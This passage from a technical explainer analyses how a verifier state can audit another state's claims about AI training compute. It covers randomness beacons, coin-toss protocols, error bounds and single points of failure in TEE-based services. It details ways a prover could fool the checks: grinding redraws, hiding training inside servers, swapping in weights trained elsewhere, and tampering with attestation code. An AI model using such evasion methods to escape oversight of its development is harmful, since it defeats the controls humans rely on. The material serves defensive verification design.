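P can reduce the storage by saving the weights every 1,000 steps and recomputing the rest on demand. The saved weights occupy 810 terabytes, but P also has to keep the optimizer's state, the position in the dataset, the random seeds and the exact settings that determine the order of additions. To open a step just before a checkpoint, P must replay almost 1,000 steps and match every bit. P therefore needs equivalent chips and software when V asks, which may be many months later.

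Logs can lose data too. In 2021 a single flipped bit in another DigiCert log, Yeti 2022, left it with a published root that did not match its entries. Repairing it would have required a hash collision, so DigiCert stopped adding to it. Nobody had cheated, but the hardware fault caused the same kind of mismatch that an edit would have. Website owners could use other logs, but P would need an agreed procedure for moving an unfinished run to a new one. Otherwise, a single hardware fault could end the audit.

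### One operator or many

A beacon can fail V in three ways. Someone may learn the value early, influence it, or stop it from appearing.

The US standards agency NIST runs a beacon that publishes a signed string of 512 random bits every minute. The signature shows who published the value but not how NIST chose it. NIST necessarily knows each value before anyone else, could generate several and publish the one it prefers, and could switch the service off. Cloudflare, which helps run a rival beacon, describes NIST's as a centralized prototype. NIST also belongs to a government, which is a more basic problem for a treaty because V gains nothing from the signature if that government is P or a close ally of P.

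The rival beacon is drand, which a coalition called the League of Entropy operates. It divides a signing key among its members so that no one of them ever holds the whole key. The idea is easiest to see with a threshold of two. Take a line $f(x) = s + ax$, where $s$ is the secret key, and give member $i$ the share $f(i)$. One point on a line reveals nothing about where it crosses zero, but two points determine it:

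$$s = 2f(1) - f(2).$$

For each round, member $i$ multiplies its share by a hash of the round's message $m$ to make a partial signature $\sigma_i = f(i)\,H(m)$. Anyone can combine two of them into the group's signature,

$$\sigma = 2\sigma_1 - \sigma_2 = s\,H(m),$$

without learning $s$. The random value is a hash of $\sigma$. Real networks use a curve of higher degree so that the threshold $t$ can be larger.

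Only one valid signature exists for each message, so the members can publish the value or withhold it, but they cannot choose it. According to drand's *Security Model*, an attacker below the threshold cannot predict anything, while one at the threshold can compute every future value but still cannot change any of them. A8 refers to predicting or steering the value, but only prediction is a realistic worry for drand.

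drand's *Join us as a partner!* gave the membership as 15 independent organisations in mid-2026. The threshold must exceed half the nodes, according to drand's *Concepts*, so with one node each it would be at least 8. The last exact figures that drand's developers gave, in Randamu's *fastnet to be sunset long live quicknet*, concern an older network, which they cut from 21 nodes with a threshold of 11 to 14 nodes with a threshold of 8. V should ask the operators for the current number. It cannot work the number out from the beacon's output, because the signature would be identical if one person held the whole key.

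The identity of the operators matters as much as their number. In late 2025, League of Entropy's *Providing publicly verifiable Decentralized Randomness as a Service* listed 24 partners by country. Six were only in the United States, six only in Switzerland and three only in China. If each partner had run a node, the smallest permitted threshold would have been 13, one more than the 12 partners listed only in the United States or only in Switzerland. Threshold Association's *Advancing Threshold Cryptography* explains that one Swiss association also maintains the software and stewards the coalition.

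Shared software has already undermined the threshold once. *drand v2.0 security post-mortem* (McClurg, 2025) describes a bug that let one operator's node issue commands to the others. A rogue operator could have expelled other members, accepted the new terms on behalf of those who remained, and repeated this until its own nodes met the threshold, giving it the group's key. The bug lasted from June 2024 until a member reported it in February 2025, even though developers had reviewed every line and auditors had examined the cryptography. McClurg is confident that nobody exploited it on a major network, because the expulsions would have been obvious. Still, during those eight months V would have had to trust every operator rather than only a majority.

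The drand signature also relies on elliptic curves, so V must assume that nobody can compute the group's private key from its public key. The ledger lacks this hardness assumption. A large quantum computer could compute the key, but P benefits from a prediction only if it has one before the draw, so a quantum computer built in 2040 would not cast doubt on an audit from 2026. Confidentiality is different, because an attacker can record encrypted data now and decrypt it later.

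### A coin toss between two states

P and V might prefer to trust no outside operator. In a commit-and-reveal toss, each picks a random number and publishes a hash of it, which commits it to the number without showing it. Once both hashes are public, both sides reveal, and the result is

$$r = r_P \oplus r_V,$$

where $\oplus$ compares the two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If either number is random and independent of the other, so is $r$. The hash has to include the sender's name. Otherwise P could copy V's commitment, wait for V to reveal, and reveal the same number, which would make every bit of $r$ zero.

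A harder problem to solve is that a party can refuse to reveal. The party that reveals last learns $r$ before the other does. If P reveals last and sees that the sample includes a step where it cheated, it can decline to reveal and blame a technical fault. If the two sides then toss again, P gets a second chance to avoid being caught.

| | Who can learn the value early | Who can bias it | Who can stop it |
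|---|---|---|---|
| One operator (NIST) | The operator | The operator | The operator |
| Threshold group (15 nodes, threshold 8) | Any 8 operators together | Nobody, if the signature scheme holds | Any 8 operators |
| Toss in which P reveals first | V | V, by refusing to reveal | Either state |

More elaborate protocols cannot remove the problem. Richard Cleve proved this in 1986 for two parties who toss a coin over $r$ rounds of messages, where an honest party must end with a bit even if the other quits. One of them can always bias the other's bit by at least a constant divided by $r$.

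His argument uses backup bits, the values each party would output if the other quit at that moment. Before any messages, the two backup bits are independent, so for a fair coin they match half the time. At the end they always match, so over $r$ rounds at least one message must raise the rate of agreement by an amount on the order of $1/r$. A party that uses its own backup bit to decide whether to quit around that message can shift the other's result by a similar amount. Cryptography can usually make errors exponentially small with little extra work, but here limiting the bias to $2^{-60}$ would take about $2^{60}$ rounds.

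The theorem concerns protocols in which half the participants may cheat. Protocols with an honest majority can avoid the bias. With only two rivals, one cheat makes up half the participants, so no protocol can guarantee a fair result if one of them cheats. Adding operators helps only if some are neutral. If seven of drand's 14 older nodes had belonged to P's allies and seven to V's, with a threshold of 8, neither bloc could have predicted values, but either could have halted the beacon.

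P and V can work within the limits of Cleve's theorem by dropping the requirement that the honest side always end with a value. They can then treat a refusal to reveal as a breach, and P gains nothing by quitting unless the penalty for it is lighter than the penalty for cheating. They can also have P reveal first, so that P must decide whether to reveal before it knows the result. V could then refuse to reveal after seeing the sample, but it would only be abandoning its own audit.

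Delay functions can also remove the advantage of publishing last. Both states publish their numbers openly before a deadline and feed them into a calculation that takes, say, an hour and cannot be split among many processors. The last state to publish cannot learn the result in time to choose its number accordingly. The states have to assume that neither owns hardware fast enough to finish the calculation before the deadline.

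The main version of the protocol uses a secret seed held by V. This prevents P from steering the sample, but P's spies could steal the seed from V's computers. Combining the seed with a number from P would not help, because P knows that number too. A drand value does not exist until the operators sign the round, so spies cannot steal it from V before then. With drand, V has to trust the operators instead of its own security.

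### Freezing the log before the draw

A perfect log and a perfect beacon can still produce a worthless audit. A log's hashes prove the order of its entries but not the time at which P made them. A beacon's signature proves which round a value belongs to but contains no information about P's log. The assumption that links them, A9, is that the log closed before anyone could know the value:

$$t_{\text{freeze}} < t_{\text{known}}.$$

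Suppose P prepares several versions of its last hundred entries, each with false values at different steps. If the log is still open when the beacon publishes, P can post whichever version the sample misses. future-drand, an unofficial and unaudited code library for blockchain programs, describes the same trick with blocks. A block producer withholds a block until the value appears, then releases it only if the result is favourable. The library's rule is that everything affecting the outcome must be fixed before the chosen round exists. For the audit, this includes the number of steps V will sample and the formula that turns the random value into step numbers.

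Each drand round has a scheduled time, so P and V can name a round in advance. The current network, quicknet, produces a value every three seconds (drand, 2023). V must then worry about two kinds of clock error. If the clocks that timestamp the freeze run slow, a late freeze appears to be on time. If enough of the operators' clocks run fast, the network publishes the value early. A slow clock is sometimes detectable, because a published value proves that its scheduled time has arrived on the operators' clocks. An observer whose own clock hasn't reached that time knows that the clocks disagree.

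An attacker may also see the value before the public does. drand's security documentation describes an attacker who disables enough nodes that its own node is the last one needed to produce the value. The other nodes send it their partial signatures, so it can compute the value and withhold it. This doesn't help P if the log closed before the round began, but V can miss a log that closed later if it waits for the value to appear and only then checks that the log is closed. V should therefore check that the log closed before the round's scheduled time, with a margin for clock errors.

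The margin increases the storage P needs, because P has to keep the data until V has drawn the sample and checked it. At ten seconds a step, the 405-billion-parameter model adds about 24 terabytes of weights in five minutes and 290 terabytes in an hour. A margin of a few minutes is far more than ordinary clock errors require.

### Auditing one window at a time

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues outline a variant for provers who cannot keep data from the whole run:

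1. P and V divide the run into public windows, such as steps 1 to 100 and 101 to 200. Before each window begins, V publishes a commitment to a fresh seed, or both sides register a rule naming a future beacon round.
2. P trains through the window and posts its commitments as usual.
3. When the window closes, a signed or timestamped freeze certificate records the first and last steps, the log's state at both ends, the seed commitment or beacon rule, the sampling settings and the deadlines. It must be public before V opens the seed or anyone uses the beacon value.
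4. The random value selects steps from that window only.
5. P opens those steps and proves them before the deadline, and only then deletes the window's data.

V needs a fresh seed for every window. If V reused one, P would learn from its opening in the first window where the samples would fall in all the others. The variant also requires A9 to hold for every window, so a run of a million steps in windows of 100 needs 10,000 freezes, each before its own draw. Its designers acknowledge that the variant needs a separate security analysis with an explicit model of timing, and that it does not inherit the main protocol's error bound.

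As in the main protocol, a missing opening counts as non-compliance and never as grounds for a new draw. The variant applies the same rule to a failed replay, a late proof or a withdrawal after the draw, and V may not drop the step from the sample either. Gaži, Quader and Russell (2025) describe the attack that this rule prevents, which blockchain researchers call grinding: a party redraws a random value several times and keeps the result it likes best. If a sample has a one in ten chance of missing P's false steps, and P can excuse itself from ten draws, its chance of escaping rises to

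$$1 - 0.9^{11} \approx 69\%.$$

The same list of failures includes a missing seed opening, which would be V's fault. If the agreement counted it against P, V could fail an honest prover by keeping its seed secret. If the agreement allowed a new draw instead, V could discard samples the same way. A beacon rule removes V's control over the draw, but a beacon can halt, and then neither state is to blame. The agreement could name a second beacon in advance for that case, provided that P cannot cause the halt. If P could stop the first beacon after learning its value, P could use the fallback to get the redraw that the rule forbids.

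## How do the error probabilities of the layers add up?

Even if every assumption in the ledger holds and nobody gets a second random draw, V can accept a false claim through bad luck. The random sample may miss all of P's false steps, or P may guess a secret it had almost no chance of guessing. V needs an upper limit on the total probability of these events.

### The union bound

The simplest way to get a limit is to add the probabilities. If a false claim can pass only when at least one of the events $E_1, \dots, E_n$ happens, then

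$$\Pr(\text{V accepts a false claim}) \le \Pr(E_1) + \dots + \Pr(E_n).$$

By the union bound, the probability that at least one layer fails is at most the sum of the layers' error probabilities. The bound holds even when the errors are correlated, because overlap only makes the sum too large, so it suits a stack whose parts share chips and hash functions. But the sum can be far above the true probability, and a sum above 1 gives V no information.

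*NanoZK* (2026), a design for proving that a language model's output came from committed weights, uses a separate proof for each of the model's $L$ layers, plus one each for the input and output stages. If each proof fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the proofs together contribute at most $(L+2)\varepsilon$ to the total error probability. A model with 126 layers needs 128 proofs, or $2^7$, so a bound of $2^{-128}$ per proof gives a bound of $2^{-121}$ for all the proofs together.

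### The bound, term by term

For the running example, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues derive this bound on the chance that V accepts a false run:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\varepsilon \le{} & T\varepsilon_{\text{bind}} + k_s\big[(1-\alpha_\ell)^{k_\ell} + k_\ell N (1-\alpha_e)^{k_e}\big] + (1-\alpha_s)^{k_s} \\
& + (1+k_s)\,\varepsilon_{\text{zkVM}} + \varepsilon_{\text{pred}} + \varepsilon_{\text{open}} + \varepsilon_{\text{PRF}} + \varepsilon_{\text{sig}}.
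\end{aligned}
$$

The run has $T$ steps. V samples $k_s$ steps, $k_\ell$ layers in each of those steps, and $k_e$ entries (single numbers) in the result of each large matrix multiplication. Each layer has $N$ such multiplications. The three $\alpha$ values are the fractions of steps, layers and entries that P has falsified.

The first term, commitment binding, covers P opening one logged root to two different sets of values. P gets a chance to do this at each of the $T$ steps, so we multiply the error by $T$.

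The bracket covers the ways the checks inside a step can miss an error. V may draw a false step but open only its honest layers, or open a false layer but check only its honest entries. The next term, $(1-\alpha_s)^{k_s}$, is the chance that every step V draws is honest.

The next source of error is proof soundness. P might forge the proof for any of the $k_s$ sampled steps, or the "genesis" proof at the start of the run, in which P carries out one training step on data that V picked at random.

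The seed commitment contributes two terms. P might predict V's secret seed ($\varepsilon_{\text{pred}}$), or V might open its commitment to a seed other than the one it chose ($\varepsilon_{\text{open}}$). The commitment also protects P, since V could otherwise choose the sample after seeing the log.

The last two terms are corrections. V uses a pseudorandom function to turn its seed into a list of steps, layers and entries. The function's outputs look random to anyone without the seed, and $\varepsilon_{\text{PRF}}$ accounts for the difference between these outputs and truly random ones. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{sig}}$ is the chance that P forges V's signature on the last log entry and so reopens the log.

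The pseudorandom function also has to use a different label for each kind of choice. Suppose V used one random number for both the step and the layer, taking the layer from the remainder after division by 126. P would know that V could check only layer 122 at step 500, and could falsify any other layer of that step without risk of being caught.

The values below are for a run of a million steps in which P falsified 1 percent of the steps and 1 percent of the entries in each operation it altered. V samples 1,000 steps, opens all 126 layers of each and checks 4,605 entries per multiplication. For illustration, the proofs have 100 bits of security and every other cryptographic error probability is $2^{-128}$.

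| Source of error | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment binding | $10^6 \times 2^{-128}$ | $3 \times 10^{-33}$ |
| Layers inside a step | V opens all of them | 0 |
| Entries inside a layer | $1{,}000 \times 126 \times 21 \times 0.99^{4605}$ | $2 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| Step sampling | $0.99^{1000}$ | $4.3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Proof soundness | $1{,}001 \times 2^{-100}$ | $8 \times 10^{-28}$ |
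| Seed commitment | $2 \times 2^{-128}$ | $6 \times 10^{-39}$ |
| Corrections | $2 \times 2^{-128}$ | $6 \times 10^{-39}$ |

(The 21 comes from seven multiplications per layer, each of which leads to two more when training works backwards through the model.)

The step-sampling error is about two billion times larger than the next term, so the total is $4.3 \times 10^{-5}$, or one in 23,000. Upgrading P's proofs from 100 bits to 128 would not meaningfully change that total. Proof strength matters more for a blockchain that proves every block, because it has no step-sampling error to outweigh the error from a weak proof. Kadianakis defends the 128-bit target on the grounds that anyone who forged a proof could create money from nothing.

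However, $2^{-100}$ is the chance of success per attempt, and P can retry in private. At $10^{15}$ attempts a second, P would succeed within a year with a probability of roughly $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$. That is still 1,700 times smaller than the step-sampling term, but V could shrink that term to the same size by drawing about 1,740 steps. Beyond that point, stronger proofs would start to help.

### How much cheating a sample can catch

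More samples reduce the step-sampling term quickly, because doubling the number of samples squares the probability of a miss. If 1 percent of steps are false, V needs about 2,760 samples to reduce that probability to $2^{-40}$, roughly one in a trillion, and about 8,830 to reduce it to $2^{-128}$.

But P decides how many steps to falsify. With 1,000 samples from a million steps, V's chances are:

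| False steps | Chance that V draws at least one |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | Practically certain |
| 10,000 | 99.996% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.1% |

For a compute cap, the top of the table may matter most. If P trains on $a$ times as much data as it committed to, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that at least a fraction $1 - 1/a$ of the steps must use undeclared data, so the probability that $Q$ samples all miss it is at most $a^{-Q}$. Seven samples catch a doubling of the data with 99 percent probability, and 49 catch a 10 percent increase with the same probability. Falsifying 1 percent of steps would let P use only about 1 percent more data, too little to justify the risk.

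A single false step is valuable to P if it brings in work done elsewhere. Suppose P trains better weights of the same shape on hidden machines and swaps them in at step 600,000. P computes every later step correctly from the new weights, so only the swap is false, and V has a 0.1 percent chance of drawing it. To raise that chance to 99 percent, V would have to sample 990,000 steps. In practice V depends on A11, the assumption that P has no undeclared cluster, and sampling provides almost no protection if A11 is false.

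The prover could remove the step-sampling term by proving every step. The preprint's estimates imply that this would occupy 16,384 AI chips for nearly 50 years for a million-step run, and the verifier would still be sampling within each step. Sampling error also arises without zero-knowledge proofs. Cankaya prefers to re-run the work in isolated facilities, but also saves effort by sampling at random from records the prover has already committed to.

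*zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives an error bound that doesn't involve step sampling. Its proof covers a complete evaluation of a finished model on text the auditor chooses. The statistical error is below $2^{-209}$, so the cryptographic terms, at about $2^{-128}$ each, determine the total error of roughly $2^{-127}$. The proof provides evidence of how the finished model performs, but it does not check the individual steps that produced the model.

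### Why V should open every layer

The table above assumed that V opens all 126 layers of each sampled step. Suppose instead that V samples layers too, and that P has falsified 10 percent of the layers in each false step. The layer term is then

$$1{,}000 \times 0.9^{k_\ell},$$

which falls below the step-sampling term only when $k_\ell$ reaches about 161. The model has 126 layers. On these figures V has to open every layer, and the term then disappears because there is nothing left to miss.

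The union bound is too pessimistic here. Multiplying by 1,000 treats P as successful if any one false step slips through, whereas V rejects the run if any opened step fails. P therefore needs *every* false step that V draws to slip through. If each does so independently with probability $p$, P's chance of escaping is

$$\big(1 - \alpha_s(1-p)\big)^{k_s}.$$

With 44 layers opened, $p$ is about 0.01 and this comes to $4.8 \times 10^{-5}$, barely worse than opening all of them. The union bound for the same case is 9.7, which is above 1 and so doesn't constrain the probability.

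The same correction also makes the error estimate usable for another part of the design. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues sample only 500 entries from the output of each attention block, because checking each entry takes a lot of computation. If 1 percent of the entries are false, the probability that 500 samples miss them all is 0.7 percent. Adding this up over 126,000 layer checks gives more than 800, but the finer formula gives $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$.

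Opening 44 layers is still risky, because P can falsify just one layer per false step. V then misses that layer 65 percent of the time, and P's overall chance of escaping rises to 3 percent. Full openings are the safe choice, but they take a lot of resources. The routine audit whose resource use the preprint estimates has only ten of them, alongside thousands of smaller checks. If 1 percent of a run's steps are false, ten full openings alone would miss them all 90 percent of the time. The smaller checks add protection, but the designers chose the mix to cover different kinds of cheating, not to meet a particular error bound. V therefore can't assume that the routine audit has the error probability of one in 23,000.

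In a Manifund application to fund follow-up work, *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, one of the preprint's three authors expects that if the project fails, the most likely reason will be that it finds only robust protocols that cost too much, or affordable ones that are vulnerable to attack.

Small falsifications of matrix entries raise a similar problem. If P falsifies 1 percent of the entries, V's 4,605 samples miss them all with probability about $10^{-20}$, but V would need ten times as many samples for the same assurance if P falsified only 0.1 percent. A single false entry in a matrix of 33.5 million has a 0.014 percent chance of being caught. Nobody has shown whether P could gain anything useful from such small edits, and the preprint lists this as an open problem.

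### Honest mistakes in the sample

V's sample can also lead it to reject an honest run. Chips occasionally flip a bit without anyone noticing. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the rate at one event per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, or 100 to 1,000 events in a run of ten million chip-hours. If the run has a million steps and each event spoils one of them, a sample of 1,000 steps has a 10 to 63 percent chance of including at least one spoiled step. With 2,760 samples, the range is 24 to 94 percent. Enlarging the sample to catch more fraud therefore also makes V more likely to reject an honest P.

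The problem is worse if P saves its weights only every 1,000 steps. When P replays from a checkpoint, the bit flip does not recur, so no step matches from the one where the flip occurred until the next checkpoint. Even 100 such events would make about 5 percent of all steps impossible to reproduce, and a sample of 1,000 steps would contain about 50 of them.

V could agree to overlook a few mismatches. If it allowed up to three in a sample of 1,000, an honest P that had stored every step and suffered 1,000 events would fail 2 percent of the time instead of 63 percent. But a P that falsified 1 percent of its steps would escape detection 1 percent of the time, over 200 times more often than if V allowed none. A test that separated random faults from deliberate ones would be better, but the preprint also leaves that open.

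### Relaxing one assumption at a time

All of these figures depend on the ledger. V can see how much by dropping one assumption and recalculating.

A8 fails if P can predict the beacon. The protocol's sample depends only on the beacon's value (or on V's seed), so P can then falsify only steps that V won't check. P escapes detection every time, however many steps V samples.

A designer could limit the damage by deriving the sample from the beacon's value *and* the log's last hash. P would then learn the sample only after finishing the log. But it could finish the log in many ways, by changing some detail of the last entry, and each version would produce a new sample. If P tries $2^{20}$ versions, about a million, the number it can expect to pass is

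$$2^{20} \times 4.3 \times 10^{-5} \approx 45.$$

P needs only one attempt to succeed, and a computer can test them all quickly. Unlike in the original design, V can respond by sampling more. With 2,760 samples, the probability that any of P's million attempts succeeds is about one in a million. To keep P's chance of success to $2^{-40}$ even after $2^{64}$ attempts, V would need about 7,170 samples. Including the log's hash takes almost no extra work, and a beacon leak no longer removes all of V's protection.

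Now suppose V thinks there is a 5 percent chance that P has compromised the network cards, which act as the tap in the running example. The limit on V's chance of being deceived becomes

$$0.05 + 0.000043 = 0.050043.$$

Sampling 2,760 steps instead of 1,000 would reduce this to 0.050000. An inspection that halved V's doubt about the cards would reduce it to about 0.025, which no amount of sampling or cryptography could match. Small doubts about many assumptions also add up. If V gave each of the eleven assumptions a 1 percent chance of being false, the union bound would put the total at 11 percent.

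### Errors V can buy down and assumptions it cannot

The sampling error of $4.3 \times 10^{-5}$ is a property of the protocol. V and P can both calculate it, and V can make it as small as it likes by taking more samples. The 5 percent is V's opinion about something that is already true or false. If P has the cards' signing keys, it has them for all 1,000 checks, so repeating the check does not help. V can change its opinion only by finding better evidence, and another analyst might start from 1 or 20 percent.

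The cryptographic terms look like the sampling error, but they depend on assumptions. $\varepsilon_{\text{bind}}$ is $2^{-128}$ only if finding hash collisions is as hard as cryptographers believe. If someone discovers an easy method, $\varepsilon_{\text{bind}}$ becomes close to 1 and the bound becomes useless. A longer hash reduces $\varepsilon_{\text{bind}}$ if the hash function is sound, but may not help if its design is flawed.

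Some assumptions have no term in the sum. The soundness theorem in *NanoZK* rests on four conditions and adds up error values for three of them: the proof system is sound, the commitments between layers are binding, and the hash function resists collisions. The fourth condition, A6 in the running example, is that each layer's equations faithfully describe the model's arithmetic. It has no error value because a circuit either has a missing constraint or doesn't. A bug like the one in RISC Zero's zkVM would let P prove a false statement with certainty while the calculated error stayed at $8 \times 10^{-28}$.

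V should therefore report the calculated error alongside the assumptions under which it holds. Combining them into one percentage would hide whether more sampling or more inspection would reduce that percentage.

### What the designers decline to claim

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call their scheme "detection-grade" and say that it does not provide an end-to-end guarantee of $2^{-128}$. The sampling error alone rules out such a guarantee, but they also note that their analysis of the proofs includes a loss that grows with the square of the number of hashes P computes, and that they have not settled on parameters that would make the confidentiality error small enough. Wrapping the result in a Groth16 proof would not fix these problems, because a wrapper can't make the proof inside it sounder.

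They also don't claim that their guarantees hold under general composition. Their confidentiality argument covers only proofs that P produces one after another within a single audit. If V audited several of P's runs at the same time, or if other protocols shared the same random oracle or setup, V and P would need a further proof that the guarantees still held.

The analysis also assumes that the secret key the tap uses to hash traffic is kept safe. In the basic design, P's side and the tap hold the key for the whole run. The analysis does not cover a compromised tap, a tap that colludes with P, mistakes in replacing the key, or leaks through timing and power use. Moving the key into a TEE would address some of these problems but add the assumptions that a TEE requires. It would not change the one-in-23,000 sampling error.

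## Where do single points of failure hide?

The error calculations take V's ledger as given. V wrote the ledger one layer at a time, so it may omit something that belongs to no particular layer, such as who decides which software versions V accepts. It may also list one dependency twice under different names, leading V to believe it has a backup when a single event, which engineers call a common-cause failure, would defeat both safeguards.

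### Services that already combine these tools

Several companies run AI services that combine TEEs with transparency logs, and outside reviewers have published their findings. One is WhatsApp's Private Processing, which summarises users' messages on Meta's servers inside virtual machines protected by AMD processors. The WhatsApp app checks an attestation and connects only if the software appears in a log signed by the internet company Cloudflare. Meta promises in *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) that nobody outside a conversation can read it, "not even Meta or WhatsApp". Like State P, Meta owns the machines and has to convince others that it isn't misusing them.

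heise online's *Writing Help* counts 49 vulnerabilities in two audits of the system, 21 from NCC Group and 28 from Trail of Bits. The Trail of Bits team, Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, drew up a threat model from Meta's design documents. It includes Meta's own engineers, chip makers, app stores, Cloudflare, and Fastly, a company whose relay hides users' network addresses from Meta. The team rated eight of its 28 findings as high severity. Meta fully fixed 16 before launch, partly fixed four and left eight minor ones open.

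The design relied on several things that turned out to be untrue:

| What the design relied on | What Hess and colleagues found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A coordinating virtual machine checks the attestation of each NVIDIA AI chip | Nothing requested or checked one, so a fake device could have posed as a protected chip | Fixed |
| The app accepts only software in the public log | The app also accepted entries from test logs that nobody monitored | Fixed |
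| A machine checks its model files against the log before it starts | The service started even if the check failed | Fixed |
| Researchers can find malicious code in the published software | One engineer could hide code that even Meta's own security staff would probably miss | Partly fixed |
| The log is append-only | Cloudflare and Meta together could rewrite its history | Open |

The last problem arose because Cloudflare signed each period's entry without including a hash of the previous one, so two readers who agreed on the latest entry could still have seen different histories. Hess and colleagues recommended linking the entries, as P's log does in the running example. Meta replied that an attack would require two companies to cooperate, and that future versions would not depend on trusting any particular third party.

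Google's Private AI Compute has a more obvious single point of failure. Borg Prime, the program that manages every task on Google's network, checks each server's attestation and issues a signed token that other servers rely on. NCC Group's review of the system, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), concludes that user data can leak only through Borg Prime, the service that holds the decryption keys, or Google's own AI chips. Google controls all three, so it could decide as an organisation to expose the data.

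The reviewers consider this unavoidable, because whatever hardware runs the model needs access to the data, and they say the design protects strongly against a rogue employee. But V's adversary is P as a whole, so V would gain little from a design in which P's own software certifies P's servers.

Anderson and colleagues also found that only Google and the auditors it admits could verify the system's components. Anderson's team could not tell whether some configuration files that affect security were missing from the log. Google calls the external audit a foundational step and plans to allow more independent verification later.

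Apple's stated requirements for Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, include protecting users from Apple's own staff and from attacks that single out one user. Apple publishes the server software for inspection, and its devices send requests only to servers whose software appears in a public log. However, Apple makes the server chips, the server software and the phone that checks them, so users depend on one company at every step.

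The independent audits of Meta and Google also share a gap, because both assessed the company's own code but not the processors underneath it. Hess and colleagues did not review AMD's or NVIDIA's firmware, and Anderson and colleagues excluded the AMD platform.

### Shared keys, hash functions and libraries

Two products with different names can depend on the same key. Intel sells two kinds of TEE: SGX, which protects a single program, and TDX, which protects a virtual machine. Chuang and colleagues point out that attestation for both relies on one Intel-signed enclave. Suppose V accepts evidence from either product, and let $R$ be the assumption that this enclave keeps its key secret. If $X$ and $Y$ are everything else that SGX and TDX need, respectively, V's condition is

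$$(X \wedge R) \vee (Y \wedge R) = R \wedge (X \vee Y).$$

The right side shows that $R$ is a single point of failure, even though the left side looks like two alternatives. V can find such overlaps only if it traces each product's assumptions back to the root key. If the ledger listed only "SGX is secure" and "TDX is secure", V would miss the shared enclave.

AMD customers can create a similar overlap themselves. A company can ask AMD for one attestation key and load it into many processors. Hess and colleagues advise against this, because an insider could physically attack one processor in private, extract the shared key and sign false reports. The compromised machine would never appear in a log, so auditors could not detect the theft.

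A4, the assumption about hash collisions, already appears under three of V's five sub-claims. Flame, espionage software discovered in 2012, used such a collision in the old hash function MD5 to forge a Microsoft certificate and pass itself off as a Windows update. Cryptographers had published MD5 collisions eight years earlier, but part of Microsoft's certificate system still accepted the function. V therefore has to check every component for old hash functions, including those the protocol's designers didn't choose.

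Several components can also share a software library. In WhatsApp's virtual machines, the OpenSSL library performed the private-key operations for both the attestation certificates and the encrypted connections. The installed version had known flaws, including one that could leak information through the time it took to compute a signature. Hess and colleagues found no way to use these flaws against the service, but an exploitable leak could have exposed both kinds of key at once. In the running example, the network cards, the log and V's checking program could all contain the same signature code, and this would not appear in any of the eleven ledger lines.

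Different systems can also rely on the same outside organisations. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) on WhatsApp names Cloudflare and Fastly as third parties with key roles. Google uses the same two companies to hide its users' network addresses. Anderson and colleagues think that if Google and a relay company worked together against a user, the most likely cause would be a legal demand such as a court order. If V chose log witnesses from different companies in one country, a single court might be able to compel them all.

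### The verifier's own checks

Assumption A10 is that V's software accepts only valid proofs. V also needs a list of the measurements it will accept and software to check attestations, but the ledger has no line for either.

In the WhatsApp app, such checks could fail even when every signature was genuine. The app required a minimum version of AMD's firmware but relied on the firmware to report its own version number, so AMD's separate key for each version gave no protection against old, flawed firmware. The app also didn't require a fresh value in each attestation. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that someone who broke into a protected machine once could have saved its report and keys, then used them to run a fake server indefinitely. Meta fixed both problems.

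Trail of Bits thinks negative testing, in which testers deliberately supply bad inputs, could have caught many of the flaws. A checker that accepts every valid example may still be missing a check, so before P's run begins, V should test its checker with old attestations, entries from the wrong log and proofs for a different run.

V's list of approved measurements can also cover less than V thinks. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* describes code integrity as a guarantee that unauthorised entities cannot add or alter code in a TEE. Hess and colleagues found that the host could get around this guarantee because it supplied a settings file after the processor had measured the software. That file could make the machine load a malicious program at startup, and the attestation would still have matched the approved measurement.

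A dishonest engineer could also get a bad measurement approved. Meta's staff compiled the bootloader, the program that starts each virtual machine, by hand, and nobody checked the result against its source. Hess and colleagues describe how an engineer might have exploited this. The bootloader is supposed to compare all 32 bytes of a hash before it loads the rest of the system. If the engineer changed it to compare only the first four bytes, an attacker would need about

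$$2^{32} \approx 4.3 \text{ billion}$$

attempts to build a malicious file that passed, which is easy for an ordinary computer. Matching the full hash would take about $2^{256}$. The hash function would be as strong as ever, so A4 would remain true, and normal tests would show no difference.

### Who can change the approved versions

Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta require approval from two engineers on independent teams before publishing a new measurement. P and V could similarly require both states to sign every change. Neither state could then introduce a bad version alone, but either could block an urgent security fix during a months-long run.

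The rule would have to cover more than the cards' firmware. When a zkVM's circuit changes, V's program needs a new verification key, which specifies the circuit to check proofs against. Anyone who can replace that key can make V accept proofs from a circuit with a missing constraint. Log witnesses and beacon operators also update their software. The WhatsApp app contains AMD's root key and Cloudflare's public key, so anyone who can replace the app can replace the keys it trusts. Hess and colleagues treated the app stores as out of scope.

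V should therefore add a line to the ledger stating that nobody can change an approved version without V's agreement. V also needs a way to withdraw approval. WhatsApp's log entries originally never expired, so an attacker could have gone back to an old version after researchers published a flaw in it. Hess and colleagues suggested a minimum version number and, in the longer term, entries that last only 24 hours.

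Meta's security model allows malicious code to run for a while, as long as someone is likely to discover it eventually. This standard is less suitable for a compute cap. If V discovers a bad firmware version a year late, P may already have trained and copied the model. Late discovery might still deter P if the penalty were heavy enough, but V would have lost the chance to stop the run.

### Places that no sensor covers

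The network cards monitor traffic between servers, so P can hide work inside a server. Take a server with eight AI chips, each performing $10^{15}$ operations per second. In 100 days it could perform

$$8 \times 10^{15} \times 8.64 \times 10^6 \approx 7 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP}.$$

Fifteen such servers would pass $10^{24}$ FLOP in total. To train one model together, they would have to exchange results, and the cards would detect that traffic. But a technician could carry the results between servers on disks. Even the 405-billion-parameter model's weights occupy only about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a single disk. Exchanging results so rarely makes training harder, so P might get a weaker model from the same compute.

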